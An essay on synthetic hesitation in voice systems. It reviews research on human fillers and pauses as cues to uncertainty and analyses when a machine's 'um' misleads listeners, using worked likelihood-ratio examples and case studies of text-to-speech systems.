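# Synthetic hesitation as a misleading signal of uncertainty or deliberation

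## What pauses and fillers reveal about a human speaker

Synthetic hesitation consists of the pauses, "um" and "uh" sounds, and late starts in a voice system's speech. People hesitate in the same ways, and their listeners use this to judge how sure a speaker is, how much thought went into an answer and sometimes how honest it is. A machine may hesitate for reasons unrelated to doubt, such as hesitant speech in its training recordings, an instruction to sound casual or a processing delay. Whether this misleads listeners depends partly on how much hesitation reveals about a human speaker.

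When someone asks "Can I borrow that book?" and the owner immediately says "all right", the borrower hears consent. If the owner says "um ... all right", the borrower still has permission but may suspect that the owner would rather keep the book. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (Dinkar, Clavel and Vasilescu, 2023) takes this example from *The feeling of another's knowing* (Brennan and Williams, 1995). When the question is factual, the listener infers something about the speaker's knowledge instead of their willingness. In a 1993 experiment by Smith and Clark, a student was asked "In which sport is the Stanley Cup awarded?", stayed silent for 1.4 seconds, said "um", waited another second and said "hockey". The student appears to have searched for the answer or guessed, whereas an immediate "hockey" would have suggested that the student knew it.

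The student's reply contains two silent pauses. Ordinary speech is full of tiny gaps, so researchers set a minimum length; Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, counted silences longer than 200 milliseconds. The "um" is a filler, a sound that occupies a pause (linguists also call it a filled pause). Speakers can also hesitate by holding a syllable past its normal length. In a related sign, Fox Tree and Clark (1997) proposed, speakers pronounce "the" to rhyme with "see" when they are about to break off. The response delay is the time from the end of the question to the start of the answer. Smith and Clark timed it to the word "hockey", so it included both silences and the "um".

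Pauses and fillers are hesitations, which are one kind of disfluency. Others include repetitions, false starts and self-corrections. English speakers produce about six disfluencies per 100 words, according to a count that Yılmaz and colleagues cite.

### Why people hesitate

According to Barr's *Trouble in Mind*, speakers may hesitate because they cannot recall a word, do not feel confident in a claim, or need extra time to plan a complex utterance. Only the lack of confidence is doubt about the content, but a listener may hear the same "um" in all three cases.

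*Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) uses a model in which a speaker settles on a message, finds words and grammar for it, and then articulates them. People speak in installments, often starting a sentence before they have worked out the later parts, and they stop when the next installment is not ready.

Fillers are most common at the start of a new stretch of speech, where planning is hardest. Clark and Fox Tree counted them in the London–Lund corpus, a collection of conversations among British adults, mostly academics, recorded between 1961 and 1976. Speakers produced 43 fillers per 1,000 opportunities at the boundary of an intonation unit (a stretch of speech under a single melody), 27 after the first word, and 13 later on. Bailey and Ferreira (2007) likewise describe fillers as most likely just before a complex phrase. A speaker who hesitates at such a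 point may be sure of the facts but need time to plan a long sentence.

Searching for a single word produces similar delays. One speaker in the London–Lund recordings broke off twice while describing a sense of hollowness underfoot, then explained that they could not find the word. Dinkar and colleagues report an older finding by Beattie and Butterworth that speakers hesitate more before rare words and, among equally common words, before those that are improbable in context. In these cases the speaker lacks the word, though the thought may be quite clear.

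Hesitation is most closely tied to uncertainty when a speaker is checking memory. Koriat (1995) points out that people can answer some questions with "I have no idea" at once, without searching. Most people asked for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents realize immediately that they do not know it. At other times, people fail to retrieve a name but have a feeling of knowing, a sense that the name is in memory and will come later. So a delay often means that the speaker has some reason to keep searching, and an instant reply can mean either that the speaker knows the answer or that they know a search would be pointless.

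Some hesitation has more to do with the other person. Maclay and Osgood suggested in 1959 that speakers fill pauses to keep their turn, because a long silence might let someone else start talking. Clark and Fox Tree found that speakers also use fillers to invite the other person to talk. A job applicant said that she now had to see "the u:h", and her interviewer supplied the title of the person she was to meet next. Speakers also delay while they choose. A guest offered vermouth, whisky or wine answered "uh, oh dear", which is a kind of deliberation, though not about a fact. A person who wants to refuse a favor may know the answer immediately but delay saying it out of politeness. The owner of the book could be doing this.

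### Word or symptom

Researchers disagree about what "um" is. Clark and Fox Tree argued that "uh" and "um" are English words, interjections like "oh" and "ah", and that speakers use "uh" to announce a minor delay and "um" to announce a major one. The rival view, which they quote from the psycholinguist Willem Levelt, is that a filler is a symptom of trouble the speaker has just run into and otherwise means nothing.

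On Clark and Fox Tree's account, "um" is a word that announces a delay rather than doubt, and the listener works out the reason for the delay from the situation. They collected 16 interpretations of fillers from earlier research and their own examples, including being in doubt, searching for a word, wanting the turn to speak, giving it up and being polite. Dictionaries do define "um" as a word for doubt, but Clark and Fox Tree objected that lexicographers had relied on dialogue invented by novelists and playwrights.

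Clark and Fox Tree's main evidence is that speakers seem to know how long they will be delayed. In the London–Lund recordings, a further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" only 29% of the time, and the pauses after "um" were more than twice as long. Clark and Fox Tree also found that the choice of filler varied independently of its length. The choice between "uh" and "um" mattered mainly for the delay afterwards, while length was mainly related to the delay before, which preceded 48% of drawn-out fillers and 28% of fillers of normal length. This independence is hard to explain if, as a defender of the symptom view could argue, "um" is only an "uh" stretched by bigger trouble.

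They also argued that speakers have some control over their fillers. In a study they cite, lecturers at Columbia University used 3.23 fillers a minute in lectures and 5.18 in interviews, although they paused more in lectures. In another experiment, people speaking in time to a metronome used 2.06 fillers a minute, compared with 8.98 when they spoke freely at the same overall rate. People also used fewer fillers as they got drunker, which counts against the idea that fillers come out automatically whenever speech gets difficult. Fillers also differ between languages. Japanese speakers use fillers such as "ano" and "eeto", so the sounds are at least partly learned.

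The opposing evidence concerns mental load. Dinkar and colleagues review findings that longer utterances contain more disfluencies and that speakers slow down and use more fillers when they face unanticipated choices. Speakers' ability to control fillers does not settle the question, since people can also suppress a cough, and Clark and Fox Tree themselves say that speakers are usually unaware of choosing a filler. Yılmaz and colleagues compared 25 people speaking to a visible listener with 25 speaking to a listener behind a curtain and found no difference in disfluency. This result gives little support to the idea that speakers adjust these sounds for an audience, but the test was weak because the listener could hear the speaker in both conditions and stayed silent while people reasoned aloud.

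Dinkar and colleagues conclude that the results are mixed and that speakers probably use fillers sometimes strategically and sometimes without meaning to, which seems right. Either way, "um" is better evidence of delay than of doubt. But if "um" is even partly a word, a speaker can also say it when nothing is delaying the answer.

### What speakers know and what listeners hear

The validity of hesitation as a cue, meaning how closely it follows what the speaker knows, is easily confused with how much listeners rely on it. Listeners could rely heavily on a poor cue or ignore a good one, and an experiment has to measure both speakers and listeners to detect either mistake.

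Smith and Clark asked 25 students 40 general-knowledge questions each in a conversational setting. The answers were single words, so the students had no grammar to plan. The students then rated their feeling of knowing for each question, meaning how strongly they felt they would recognize the correct answer, and took a multiple-choice test on the same questions. The weaker the feeling of knowing, the longer students took to answer and the more often they used fillers, a rising tone or a face-saving remark. But when they gave no answer, they said "I don't know" faster the weaker the feeling was, as Koriat's account of memory would predict.

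The fillers were not equally informative. Students took an average of 8.83 seconds to reach their answer when they said "um", 2.65 seconds when they said "uh" and 2.23 seconds when they used no filler. So "um" went with a long search, while answers with "uh" took less than half a second longer than those with no filler. These results concern the cue's validity as a guide to the speaker's search and the speaker's own feeling. Smith and Clark did not study how listeners would interpret it.

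Brennan and Williams repeated Smith and Clark's experiment, then played some of the recorded replies to new listeners. The listeners judged from the delivery how well each speaker knew the answer, an estimate Brennan and Williams called the feeling of another's knowing. Listeners gave lower estimates for answers that came late or ended on a rising tone, but higher estimates for "I don't know" when it came after a longer delay. They had evidently picked up the same reversal that Smith and Clark had found in speakers.

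Brennan and Williams also compared fillers with silences of equivalent length. Answers sounded less sure after "uh" or "um" than after a silent pause, and a speaker who said "I don't know" seemed more likely to know the answer if a filler came first. The fillers were short, averaging 344 milliseconds for "uh" and 527 for "um", so listeners were responding to the sound itself and not only to the delay. This is good evidence that listeners use fillers as a cue and interpret them in the right direction, but they can still give the cue too much weight.

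Both experiments used vocal evidence. In *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty* (2003), Marc Swerts, Emiel Krahmer and their colleagues at Tilburg University also studied the speaker's face. They filmed 20 Dutch speakers, asked them 40 questions each, and had them rate their feeling of knowing from 1 to 7. Four people then labeled the recordings for fillers, delays, pitch, eyebrow movements, gaze, smiles and what the team called a "funny face". The ratings matched performance fairly well, averaging 6.55 for correct answers, 5.29 for wrong ones and 3.03 where the speaker gave no answer.

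The table shows the average feeling of knowing, as speakers rated it themselves, with and without three of the vocal cues. (The column headings in the original tables appear to be the wrong way round. The direction here follows the paper's text and its correlations.)

| Cue in the response | Answers: with cue | Answers: without | Non-answers: with cue | Non-answers: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
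| Filler | 5.79 | 6.50 | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| Delay | 5.24 | 6.54 | 3.81 | 2.40 |
| High pitch at the end | 6.08 | 6.43 | 4.00 | 2.85 |

Speakers who used a filler before answering were less confident than those who did not, but they were still fairly confident, at 5.79 on a seven-point scale. The questions were easy for this group, and 82% of the answers they gave were correct, so a filler often came before a right answer that the speaker trusted. Delay was a stronger cue than fillers. The confidence gap between speakers with and without fillers was larger for non-answers, at over two points.

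To measure how listeners use these cues, Swerts and colleagues presented 60 of the responses to 120 students. A third got sound and picture, a third only sound and a third silent video. Students with sound alone rated the confident speakers 2.22 points higher than the unsure ones. The gap was 1.53 points with silent video and 2.69 points with both. The face therefore helped, though less than the voice, and part of its effect may have come from the pause, since viewers of a silent video can see that a person has not started to talk. The team had picked responses from the top and bottom of each speaker's confidence ratings, which makes the task easier than in ordinary conversation, so the gaps are not evidence that listeners overreact, even though they look much larger than the differences in the table. Yılmaz and colleagues cite the later journal article, *Audiovisual prosody and feeling of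 knowing* (Swerts and Krahmer, 2005), for the same two findings, that unsure speakers are more disfluent and that listeners take disfluent speakers to know less.

Listeners' judgments of confidence match speakers' behavior better for pauses than for pitch. *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of the confident voice, in which some researchers report that confident speakers lower their pitch and others that they raise it. Listeners in the studies it cites nonetheless take a lower voice to be more confident. Confident speakers also make fewer and shorter pauses, and listeners judge speakers who pause this way to be more confident.

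### A weaker cue than it sounds

The most direct recent test gives weaker support for disfluency as a signal of what speakers know or how confident they are. Yılmaz and colleagues asked 50 Turkish speakers 40 questions with four options each and had them reason aloud before choosing. Participants rated their feeling of knowing before they began and their confidence after answering. Disfluency predicted neither the earlier feeling of knowing nor whether the answer was right. It did predict lower confidence afterwards, but only by about 0.08 of a point on a four-point scale for each standard deviation of disfluency.

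This does not overturn Smith and Clark, because the task was so different. Participants spoke about 37 words per question instead of one, and the researchers counted all disfluencies together, including every silence longer than a fifth of a second. Nearly 96% of the responses contained at least one. A delay before a one-word answer almost certainly comes from retrieval. In a long explanation, most hesitations probably come from composing it, and any caused by doubt are hard to distinguish from the rest. Many of the questions that people ask each other and voice systems call for longer answers.

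Listeners seem to take disfluency as a sign that a speaker knows less, even in longer speech. In *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures*, Avcı, Ozer and colleagues (2025) tested whether hand gestures could make up for disfluent speech. In their first study, outlined earlier in *Investigating the Influence of Disfluencies and Gestures in Assessing Others' Knowledge* (Avcı, Eskenazi and Göksun, 2024), 42 people watched videos of speakers giving directions and rated how well each one knew the way. Fluent speakers got higher ratings, and gestures made no significant difference.

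Natural recordings differ in many ways at once, so the team then hired an actress and controlled the background, intonation and choice of words. She either kept her hands still, made gestures that depicted what she was describing, or moved her hands in time with her speech. She delivered scripted errors and pauses at fixed points in the sentences, according to *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* (Dolan, 2025), a PsyPost news report on the research. The 43 new participants rated her as less knowledgeable when she was disfluent, whatever she did with her hands.

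The result about gestures is limited because the clips lasted only two or three sentences, all about directions, and the gestures often coincided with the stumbles. *Emblem Gestures Improve Perception and Evaluation of Non-native Speech* reports the opposite for learners of Japanese. Raters found them more confident and less nervous when the learners gestured. Yılmaz and colleagues found that speakers who gestured more did feel more confident, but were not correct more often. So the viewers who ignored the gestures missed evidence of the speakers' confidence but little evidence of their knowledge.

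The actress's hesitations are more revealing than her gestures. She was reciting a script, so her pauses were, by design, unrelated to what she knew about the route. Participants still rated her lower because of them, and they could not have known from the recording that the pauses were staged.

### Limits of the cue in people

Even unscripted hesitation depends heavily on who is speaking. Among 65 speakers in the London–Lund corpus who each produced more than 1,000 words, Clark and Fox Tree found rates from 1.2 to 88.5 fillers per 1,000 words, with a median of 17.3. An "um" is notable from a speaker at the low end of that range but routine from one at the high end. A stranger who hears a single answer can't tell which kind of speaker is talking, though listeners can adjust to someone they have heard for longer. Age also matters. Krahmer and Swerts (2005), in *How children and adults produce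 and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*, report that judges read adults' uncertainty more accurately than children's.

People also hesitate when speaking a second language because they have to find the words, even if they know the subject. Someone may know which sport awards the Stanley Cup and still have to search for its English name. Clark and Fox Tree note that second-language speakers often keep using the fillers of their first language, which is one reason they continue to sound foreign. Stammering is an even weaker sign of uncertainty. A person who stammers may repeat a sound, stretch it or block on it in silence while knowing exactly which word comes next, so a listener who takes the delay for a search of memory will be wrong.

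Nerves can also slow a speaker who knows the answer, but fillers are a doubtful sign of nervousness. In a 1995 experiment by Christenfeld that Clark and Fox Tree describe, listeners judged speakers to be *more* relaxed when their "uhs" and "ums" were left in than when silent pauses replaced them. Barr and Seyfeddinipur (2010) note in *The Role of Fillers* that listeners also judge honesty and comfort with the topic from disfluency. Fluency can come from preparation. The recorded inaugural speeches of American presidents between 1940 and 1996 contain no "uh" or "um", which is evidence of rehearsal and a prepared text but very little evidence of how sure the presidents were.

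## When a machine's hesitation misleads

Even careful listeners will be misled if they judge what the presidents knew from their rehearsed speeches, or what the actress knew from her scripted pauses. Voice systems can mislead listeners in the same way, whether or not anyone meant them to.

Hesitation misleads when listeners take it as a sign that the speaker is in a certain state, such as doubt, but the speaker hesitates no more often in that state than out of it. A machine's "um" therefore misleads nobody about doubt if nobody hears it as doubt, even if its placement is arbitrary. Nor does it mislead listeners who do hear doubt if the machine says "um" more often before wrong answers than before right ones, because the "um" is then real evidence that the answer may be wrong.

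The test behind this comes from *Information without Truth* (Scarantino and Piccinini, 2010). A sign carries information about a state, on their view, if the state is more probable with the sign than without it:

P(state | sign) > P(state | no sign)

A ringing doorbell passes this test. Children sometimes ring and run away, but even then the bell carries the information that someone is *probably* there. The test therefore concerns a pattern, not a single occasion. If a person who usually hesitates out of doubt says "um" before a right answer, the listener is wrong to suspect an error but has good reason to. The same suspicion is right only by luck when a machine inserts "um" at random and the answer happens to be wrong. Scarantino and Piccinini also want the correlation to be one that people can count on in future. A link between "um" and error would be of little use to a listener if it disappeared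 with the next software update or a change of subject.

### What a system can be unsure of

The claim that "the system is unsure" may not mean anything. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) treats uncertainty as a state of the speaker and disfluency as an observable event, and warns that filler counts alone do not capture degrees of uncertainty. Researchers assess this state in people by asking for a feeling-of-knowing rating, but it is unclear what such a rating would measure in a machine.

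*Embrace your incompetence! Designing appropriate CUI communication through an ecological approach* (Becker, Doyle and Edwards, 2022) describes uncertainty in conversation as an attitude in which a speaker appraises the likelihood of error. In a more concrete sense, which doesn't depend on whether machines have attitudes, a system is unsure of an answer if the answer is likely to be wrong. To test whether "um" signals this kind of uncertainty, a researcher can put several hundred questions to a system, mark the answers, and compare the error rate after "um" with the error rate elsewhere.

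A single answer is either right or wrong, so a chance of error describes a group of answers, such as repeated attempts at one question or answers to a set of similar questions. The error rate depends on which group is chosen. A system that gets 5% of geography questions and 35% of football questions wrong has an error rate of 20% on an even mixture of the two. "The system is unsure" has a definite meaning once someone specifies the group.

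The chance of error also differs from the system's own estimate of it, which may be poor, and from a language model's uncertainty about the next word. A model may give "sofa" and "couch" similar probabilities even when the fact it is stating is not in doubt.

Listeners may also hear an "um" as a sign of deliberation, meaning work done before answering. When a person is trying to remember a fact, uncertainty and deliberation tend to go together, because weak memories take longer to retrieve. Other tasks can involve one without the other. Multiplying 37 by 48 on paper takes a while but leaves little doubt about the result, whereas a wild guess takes no time even though the guesser is unsure. A machine that says "um" while it searches a database may therefore correctly signal that it is working but mislead listeners about how uncertain it is, so a claim that a hesitation is misleading needs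 to specify what it misleads people about.

### Why the machine hesitates

Machine hesitation can be sorted by cause. Decorative hesitation is added for style and is unrelated to uncertainty or processing. Delay-covering hesitation fills the time while the system computes or looks something up. Uncertainty-linked hesitation becomes more likely as the system's estimated chance of error rises.

In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested a speech agent whose hesitations were decorative, with no doubt or computation behind them. Participants played an online game in which they and the agent took turns describing pictures for the other to find. The agent's descriptions were recordings of a synthetic voice, and for some participants the researchers had added "uh" or "um" at the start. Participants also saw a loading screen with a false message that the game was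 finding them a partner.

Participants rated the agent's competence and dependability before and after the game. Among the 56 people in the analysis, ratings fell significantly for the fluent agent but not for the disfluent one, so the "ums" didn't make the agent seem less competent overall. This is a reason to take the first part of the definition seriously, since we can't assume that every synthetic "um" comes across as doubt. But on the questionnaire, participants rated the agent as a conversation partner, not how sure it sounded about each picture. A listener could think well of a speaker in general and still doubt the answers that start with "um".

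Knowing why a system says "um" does not settle whether the "um" misleads. An "um" that covers a delay could still accompany errors if the system mainly looks up hard questions and often fails to find the answer. If the system is bad at estimating its own errors, an "um" tied to its uncertainty could be useless. The cause gives good reason to expect one result or another, but checking it requires comparing how often answers are wrong with and without an "um".

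### A hundred questions

Suppose a person answers 100 factual questions and gets 20 wrong. They say "um" before 12 of the wrong answers and 12 of the right ones. (All of these numbers are invented.) Half of the 24 answers that follow an "um" are wrong, compared with 8 of the other 76, or about 11%. The likelihood ratio is the share of wrong answers that come with an "um" divided by the share of right answers that do:

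(12/20) ÷ (12/80) = 0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4

The ratio also shows how much a listener should revise their estimate of the chance of error. Before the person speaks, the odds of a wrong answer are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Hearing "um" multiplies these odds by 4, which makes them even, so the chance of error is 50%. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. A listener who knows this speaker well will correctly expect half of the hesitant answers and 11% of the fluent ones to be wrong.

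Now suppose a machine answers the same questions with the same accuracy and places 24 "ums" at random. On average, 4.8 will come before wrong answers and 19.2 before right ones. The error rate is 20% with or without an "um", and the likelihood ratio is 1.

What happens if the listener goes on using the rule they learned from the person? After each "um" they put the risk of error at 50%, which is 30 points too high. For the 76 fluent answers they put it at about 10.5%, which is 9.5 points too low. They doubt good answers and over-trust fluent ones. These mistakes cancel out in the average. The listener expects 20 errors in all, and there are 20, so a survey asking how accurate people think the machine is would find nothing wrong. To find the problem one has to look at the answers separately. The mean calibration error, which is the average gap between the risk the listener assumes and the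 actual risk, is about 14 points:

(24 × 30 + 76 × 9.5) ÷ 100 ≈ 14.4

Another machine says "um" to fill the pause while it looks up an answer in a database. It does this for 24 of 100 questions and gets 23 of them right. It answers the other 76 without a lookup and gets 19 wrong. The error rate is 4% after "um" and 25% without it, so the human rule that "um" signals a likely error is backwards for this machine. The likelihood ratio is about 0.17, so a right answer is nearly six times as likely as a wrong one to come with an "um".

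The last column of the table supposes that the listener has time to check 24 answers and picks the ones that began with "um".

| Speaker | Error after "um" | Error without "um" | Likelihood ratio | Listener's calibration error | Errors the checks catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50% | 11% | 4 | 0 points | 12 of 20 |
| Machine with random "ums" | 20% | 20% | 1 | 14 points | about 5 of 20 |
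| Machine with lookup "ums" | 4% | 25% | 0.17 | 22 points | 1 of 20 |

With the random machine, the listener would do just as well by checking 24 answers chosen at random. With the lookup machine, they would do much better to check the fluent answers. Its "ums" carry information, and someone who had worked out that the usual pattern was reversed could use them, but a listener who interprets them as they would a person's does worse than one who ignores them.

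A machine that never hesitates can mislead too. Becker and colleagues complain that designers strip signs of hesitation from most synthetic voices, and that users then take the absence of these signs for an absence of incompetence. In the example, a listener who applied the human rule to 100 fluent answers would put the risk at 10.5% every time, when it was really 20%. This gives a calibration error of 9.5 points, which is *smaller* than the 14 points for the machine with random "ums". Adding random hesitation would bring the listener's overall trust down to the right level while making their judgments of individual answers worse. (In practice people might adjust to a voice that never hesitates and stop treating its fluency as a sign of knowledge.)

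A likelihood ratio of 4 probably overstates how informative human hesitation is, at least outside quiz questions. When Yılmaz and colleagues had people reason aloud, disfluency did not predict whether the answer was right. Listeners who took disfluency as a sign of ignorance there would have been misled by ordinary human speech, and the definition covers that case too.

### What "um" could mean

The calculation treats "um" as something like a symptom. Clark and Fox Tree think it is a word, and words can mislead in other ways. Grice's *Meaning* (1957) provides the standard way to distinguish symptoms from words.

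Grice distinguished natural from non-natural meaning. If a patient's spots mean measles in the natural sense, the patient has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus have non-natural meaning, and they can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake and it isn't. Non-natural meaning depends on what people intend. Roughly, a person means something by an action if they intend it to produce a belief in someone else, and intend this to happen partly because the other person recognizes the intention.

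Grice's examples show why the last condition is needed. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene wants the detective to believe that the man did it. But the handkerchief doesn't mean this as a sentence would, because the trick works only if the detective doesn't notice that anyone is trying to inform him. A child who feels faint and lets her mother see how pale she is also wants to produce a belief, and she doesn't mind her mother recognizing this. But her paleness is good evidence whether or not her mother recognizes the intention, so Grice did not count it as non-natural meaning either.

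On the symptom view of fillers, a human "um" is a sign that the speaker doesn't know the answer, as spots are a sign of measles. Grice's account of natural meaning is too strict for this view, because if "um" naturally meant that the speaker didn't know, no one who said it could know. Scarantino and Piccinini drop this requirement and ask only that the sign make what it signifies more likely. An "um" with a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning that speakers are four times as likely to say it when they don't know the answer as when they do, easily meets this condition.

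If "um" is instead a word for a delay, it has the same kind of meaning as the bell, and any doubt the listener infers from it is what Grice later called an implicature. Clark and Fox Tree describe how the listener might reason. A man asked about recent novels says that he has recently read, "um", *Lord of the Flies*. The interviewer can wonder why he is delaying and why he announces it. Presumably he can't recall the title and wants the interviewer to know that he is trying to. If he had just gone silent, he might have seemed distracted or unwilling to give a proper answer.

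When a machine says "um" to cover a lookup, it correctly signals a delay, and a listener who concludes that the system is fetching something is right. The listener's mistake is to infer from the fetching that the system is in doubt. With decorative hesitation, the "um" itself is the only delay, so the listener's reasoning is wrong from the start.

It is less obvious who is doing the announcing. Grice noticed a similar difficulty with traffic lights. A red light means that traffic must stop, and somebody's intentions are involved somewhere, but it would be odd to say that anybody meant this when the light changed. The intentions behind a scripted "um" would be the developer's, but in many cases the developer probably wants only to make the voice sound natural, not to convey doubt. If listeners do hear doubt, their inference is like the detective's in that it would lose its support if they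 knew how the "um" got there. Hesitation linked to uncertainty is more like the child's paleness, because it remains good evidence even when the listener knows that somebody arranged for them to notice it.

Hesitation can be deliberate without misleading. Grice pointed out that a deliberate frown can convey displeasure, just as a spontaneous one can, provided the onlooker recognizes that intention. A machine's "um" could likewise convey uncertainty if its makers linked it to the chance of error and users knew this.

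### What keeps a signal reliable

Biologists draw a related distinction between cues and signals. A cue is a feature that others can learn something from even though it doesn't exist for that purpose. Mosquitoes find people by the carbon dioxide in their breath, but nobody breathes out in order to attract mosquitoes. A signal is a feature that evolved because of its effect on those who perceive it, such as the begging of a hungry chick. (Clark and Fox Tree also call "um" a signal, but they mean it in Grice's sense.)

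An "um" that slips out while a speaker searches their memory is a cue in this sense, whereas one that a developer adds for its effect on listeners is closer to a signal, though designed rather than evolved. The distinction matters because signalers can gain by exaggerating. *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* notes that biologists widely regard begging as an honest indicator of need, although evolution is also thought to favor chicks that demand more than their parents are willing to give.

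For a long time, the leading explanation for why parents don't end up ignoring it was Amotz Zahavi's Handicap Principle (1975), which holds that signals are honest because they are costly to produce. If this were right, "um" would be unlikely to be an honest signal, since it takes almost no effort to produce. But Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that the principle is mistaken, and Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) show mathematically in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* where it goes wrong.

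In the simpler version of their model, a chick gets a benefit B from an amount of food z, and signaling for that amount adds a trade-off T, which can be a loss or a gain. Suppose that the best amount for the parent to give a chick in this condition is ẑ. Honest begging is stable if the chick also does best at ẑ, which requires B + T to have its peak there:

B′(ẑ) + T′(ẑ) = 0 and B″(ẑ) + T″(ẑ) < 0

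These conditions restrict the slope and curvature of T at the honest amount, but not its height, which is what an honest chick actually loses by signaling. That loss can be large, zero or even negative, in which case signaling itself benefits the chick. Honesty depends on a chick doing worse if it exaggerates than if it doesn't. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) likewise attributes honesty to what a signaler would lose by cheating.

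This fits human hesitation fairly well. It is hard to answer an unexpected question fluently without knowing the answer, because a speaker who starts before finding it will often say something wrong. People also usually have little to gain by sounding less sure than they are. So "um" can stay informative even though anyone can easily say it.

Neither restraint applies to a synthetic voice, which can deliver a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one and can add "um" to either. A developer might still lose customers who discovered that the "ums" signaled nothing. But to discover this, customers would have to check a good number of hesitant and fluent answers against the truth, which is the work people hope to avoid by asking a machine.

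Empty signals can also last a long time if reliable ones are common. Harmless hoverflies have wasp-like stripes, and birds leave them alone as long as there are enough wasps to make avoiding striped insects worthwhile. Most of the hesitation people have heard came from other people, so they could have good reason to keep treating it as a sign of uncertainty or deliberation, even if this fails with some machines. The analogy has limits, since people often know they are talking to a machine, whereas birds can't easily tell a hoverfly from a wasp.

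### Hard cases

The actress in Avcı and colleagues' study meets the definition because viewers judged her knowledge by scripted stumbles. But when an actor hesitates on stage, the audience usually draws conclusions about the character. If the playwright has put "um" wherever the character is in doubt, the audience is right about the character and has no opinion about the actor. The definition therefore has to say *whose* state the listener is judging. A synthetic voice reading a detective story could say "um" throughout without misleading anyone, but this excuse would not apply if the same voice were giving train times.

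The polite speaker is a harder case. Wharton, in *Pragmatics and Non-Verbal Communication*, gives the example of a man who fakes a smile while lying that something is delicious. Feigned doubt can serve the same purpose. An employee who knows that the meeting is on Thursday may tell the boss, "um, I think it might be Thursday". The hesitation misleads the boss about what the employee knows if the boss takes the doubt as real and goes off to check, but not if the boss hears it as tact, even though the doubt is feigned either way.

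The error rate depends on which occasions are counted. The employee's "ums" might be a good guide to uncertainty over a whole year but no guide at all when the employee is correcting the boss. Both figures are accurate, but the boss needs the one for corrections. For the same reason, a voice system instructed to soften bad news might need a separate test on bad news.

The most difficult case is a model that has learned from recordings of human talk and says "um" before rare words because people do. Dinkar and colleagues review work in which including fillers made a language model less uncertain about the words in spoken text, so fillers evidently help to predict what comes next. When the trained model says "um" before "ptarmigan", it may have had no difficulty with the word and may only be reproducing where speakers in the recordings tended to hesitate.

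A listener who takes this "um" to mean that an unusual word is coming will often be right, and Dinkar and colleagues report experiments in which listeners use fillers to anticipate things that are new or hard to describe. A listener who takes it as a sign of doubt could also be right, if the model makes more mistakes on topics that involve rare words. The "um" would then carry information about error, even though nobody designed the link and the model used no estimate of its own errors.

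How much would depend on the likelihood ratio. If it were 1.5 for a system that gets 20% of its answers wrong, the chance of error after an "um" would be 27%, which is above average but well below the 50% that the listener in the worked example would assume. The hesitation would lead the listener to overestimate the size of the risk, though by the definition it would not mislead about the *direction*. The calibration error is the better measure of that overestimate.

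The hesitations a model copies may also have little to do with knowledge. *Opinionated, Hesitant and Stressed* (2026) used an automatic classifier to detect filled pauses in the speech of politicians in four parliaments. The strongest predictor was speech rate. An increase of one standard deviation went with 36% fewer filled pauses. Men produced 47% fewer than women in the Croatian parliament and 60% fewer in the Serbian one, but the Czech and Polish parliaments showed no significant difference. A model trained on such speeches might learn to say "um" less often when it talks fast, or when it uses a man's voice in Serbian, and neither pattern would help a listener tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

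## How voice systems come to hesitate

Someone on the phone with a voice system can't tell by listening whether the system copied an "um" from recordings, followed a developer's instructions to say it, or used it to fill a delay.

### Copied from recordings

Older speech software read text aloud more or less as written, so it said "um" only if somebody had typed it. For *AdaSpeech 3* (2021), researchers automatically transcribed about 28 hours of speech from a podcast, with the fillers marked. They then removed the fillers and labeled each remaining speech sound 1 if an "uh" had followed it, 2 if an "um" had, and 0 otherwise. A predictor trained on these labels learned where a podcaster would be likely to put a filler in a new sentence. It had no information about whether the sentence was true, so the fillers it added did not indicate doubt about the content.

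Later speech models add fillers without a separate predictor. Wang and Székely (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model*, tested Bark, an open model that turns text into speech by predicting small units of sound one after another, much as a language model predicts words. They gave it 2,400 lines of written dialogue and counted the fillers with speech recognition software. Bark's user picks a voice by supplying a short sample of a speaker, and the rate of fillers depended heavily on that sample. Bark added an average of 0.55 fillers per line with one of the ten voices and none with four others. A conventional system they tested for comparison added almost none with any voice and paused for less time.

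Every voice read the same lines, so the differences between voices can't come from the content. A developer who picks a voice because it sounds friendly may also be picking how often it hesitates.

Dessa, which the payments company Block released as a research preview in October 2026, relies most on learning from recordings. According to Block's *Dessa*, the company trained it from scratch on recorded human conversation, without any text. Dessa is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and talk at the same time, and it learned pauses, breathing and timing along with the words. In the Newsweek commentary *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, Croucher (2026) writes that it keeps "every little sigh and giggle and stumble". Block also reports that the model runs faster than real time, so its pauses are unlikely to be caused by slow computation.

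Bark's words come from text it is given, whereas Dessa generates both its words and their timing, and all its information about the world came from the same conversations as its pauses. People in those conversations presumably hesitated more when they were unsure, and Dessa may have learned this pattern. But the pattern would reflect what people find difficult, which isn't always what Dessa finds difficult. In one of Block's demonstrations, a person can't remember a movie's title and Dessa supplies it. Dessa's training conversations could also have included very little about a subject that people discuss fluently. Its hesitation is best treated as decorative until somebody compares its error rates when it hesitates and when it doesn't. Block's recordings can't settle this because, as Croucher notes, they are hand-picked.

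Developers' accounts can leave it unclear how a voice system came to hesitate. Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation between synthetic hosts. Willison quotes Google's Steven Johnson describing a last stage that adds "disfluencies" to a "kind of sterile script". Latent Space, in its introduction to an interview with two people behind the feature, states that the language model does not write the pauses and the "uh" into the transcript. Johnson and Latent Space may be describing different versions or different sounds. In both accounts the hesitation is added after the script exists, so a host who seems to be searching for a thought is speaking lines that were already written.

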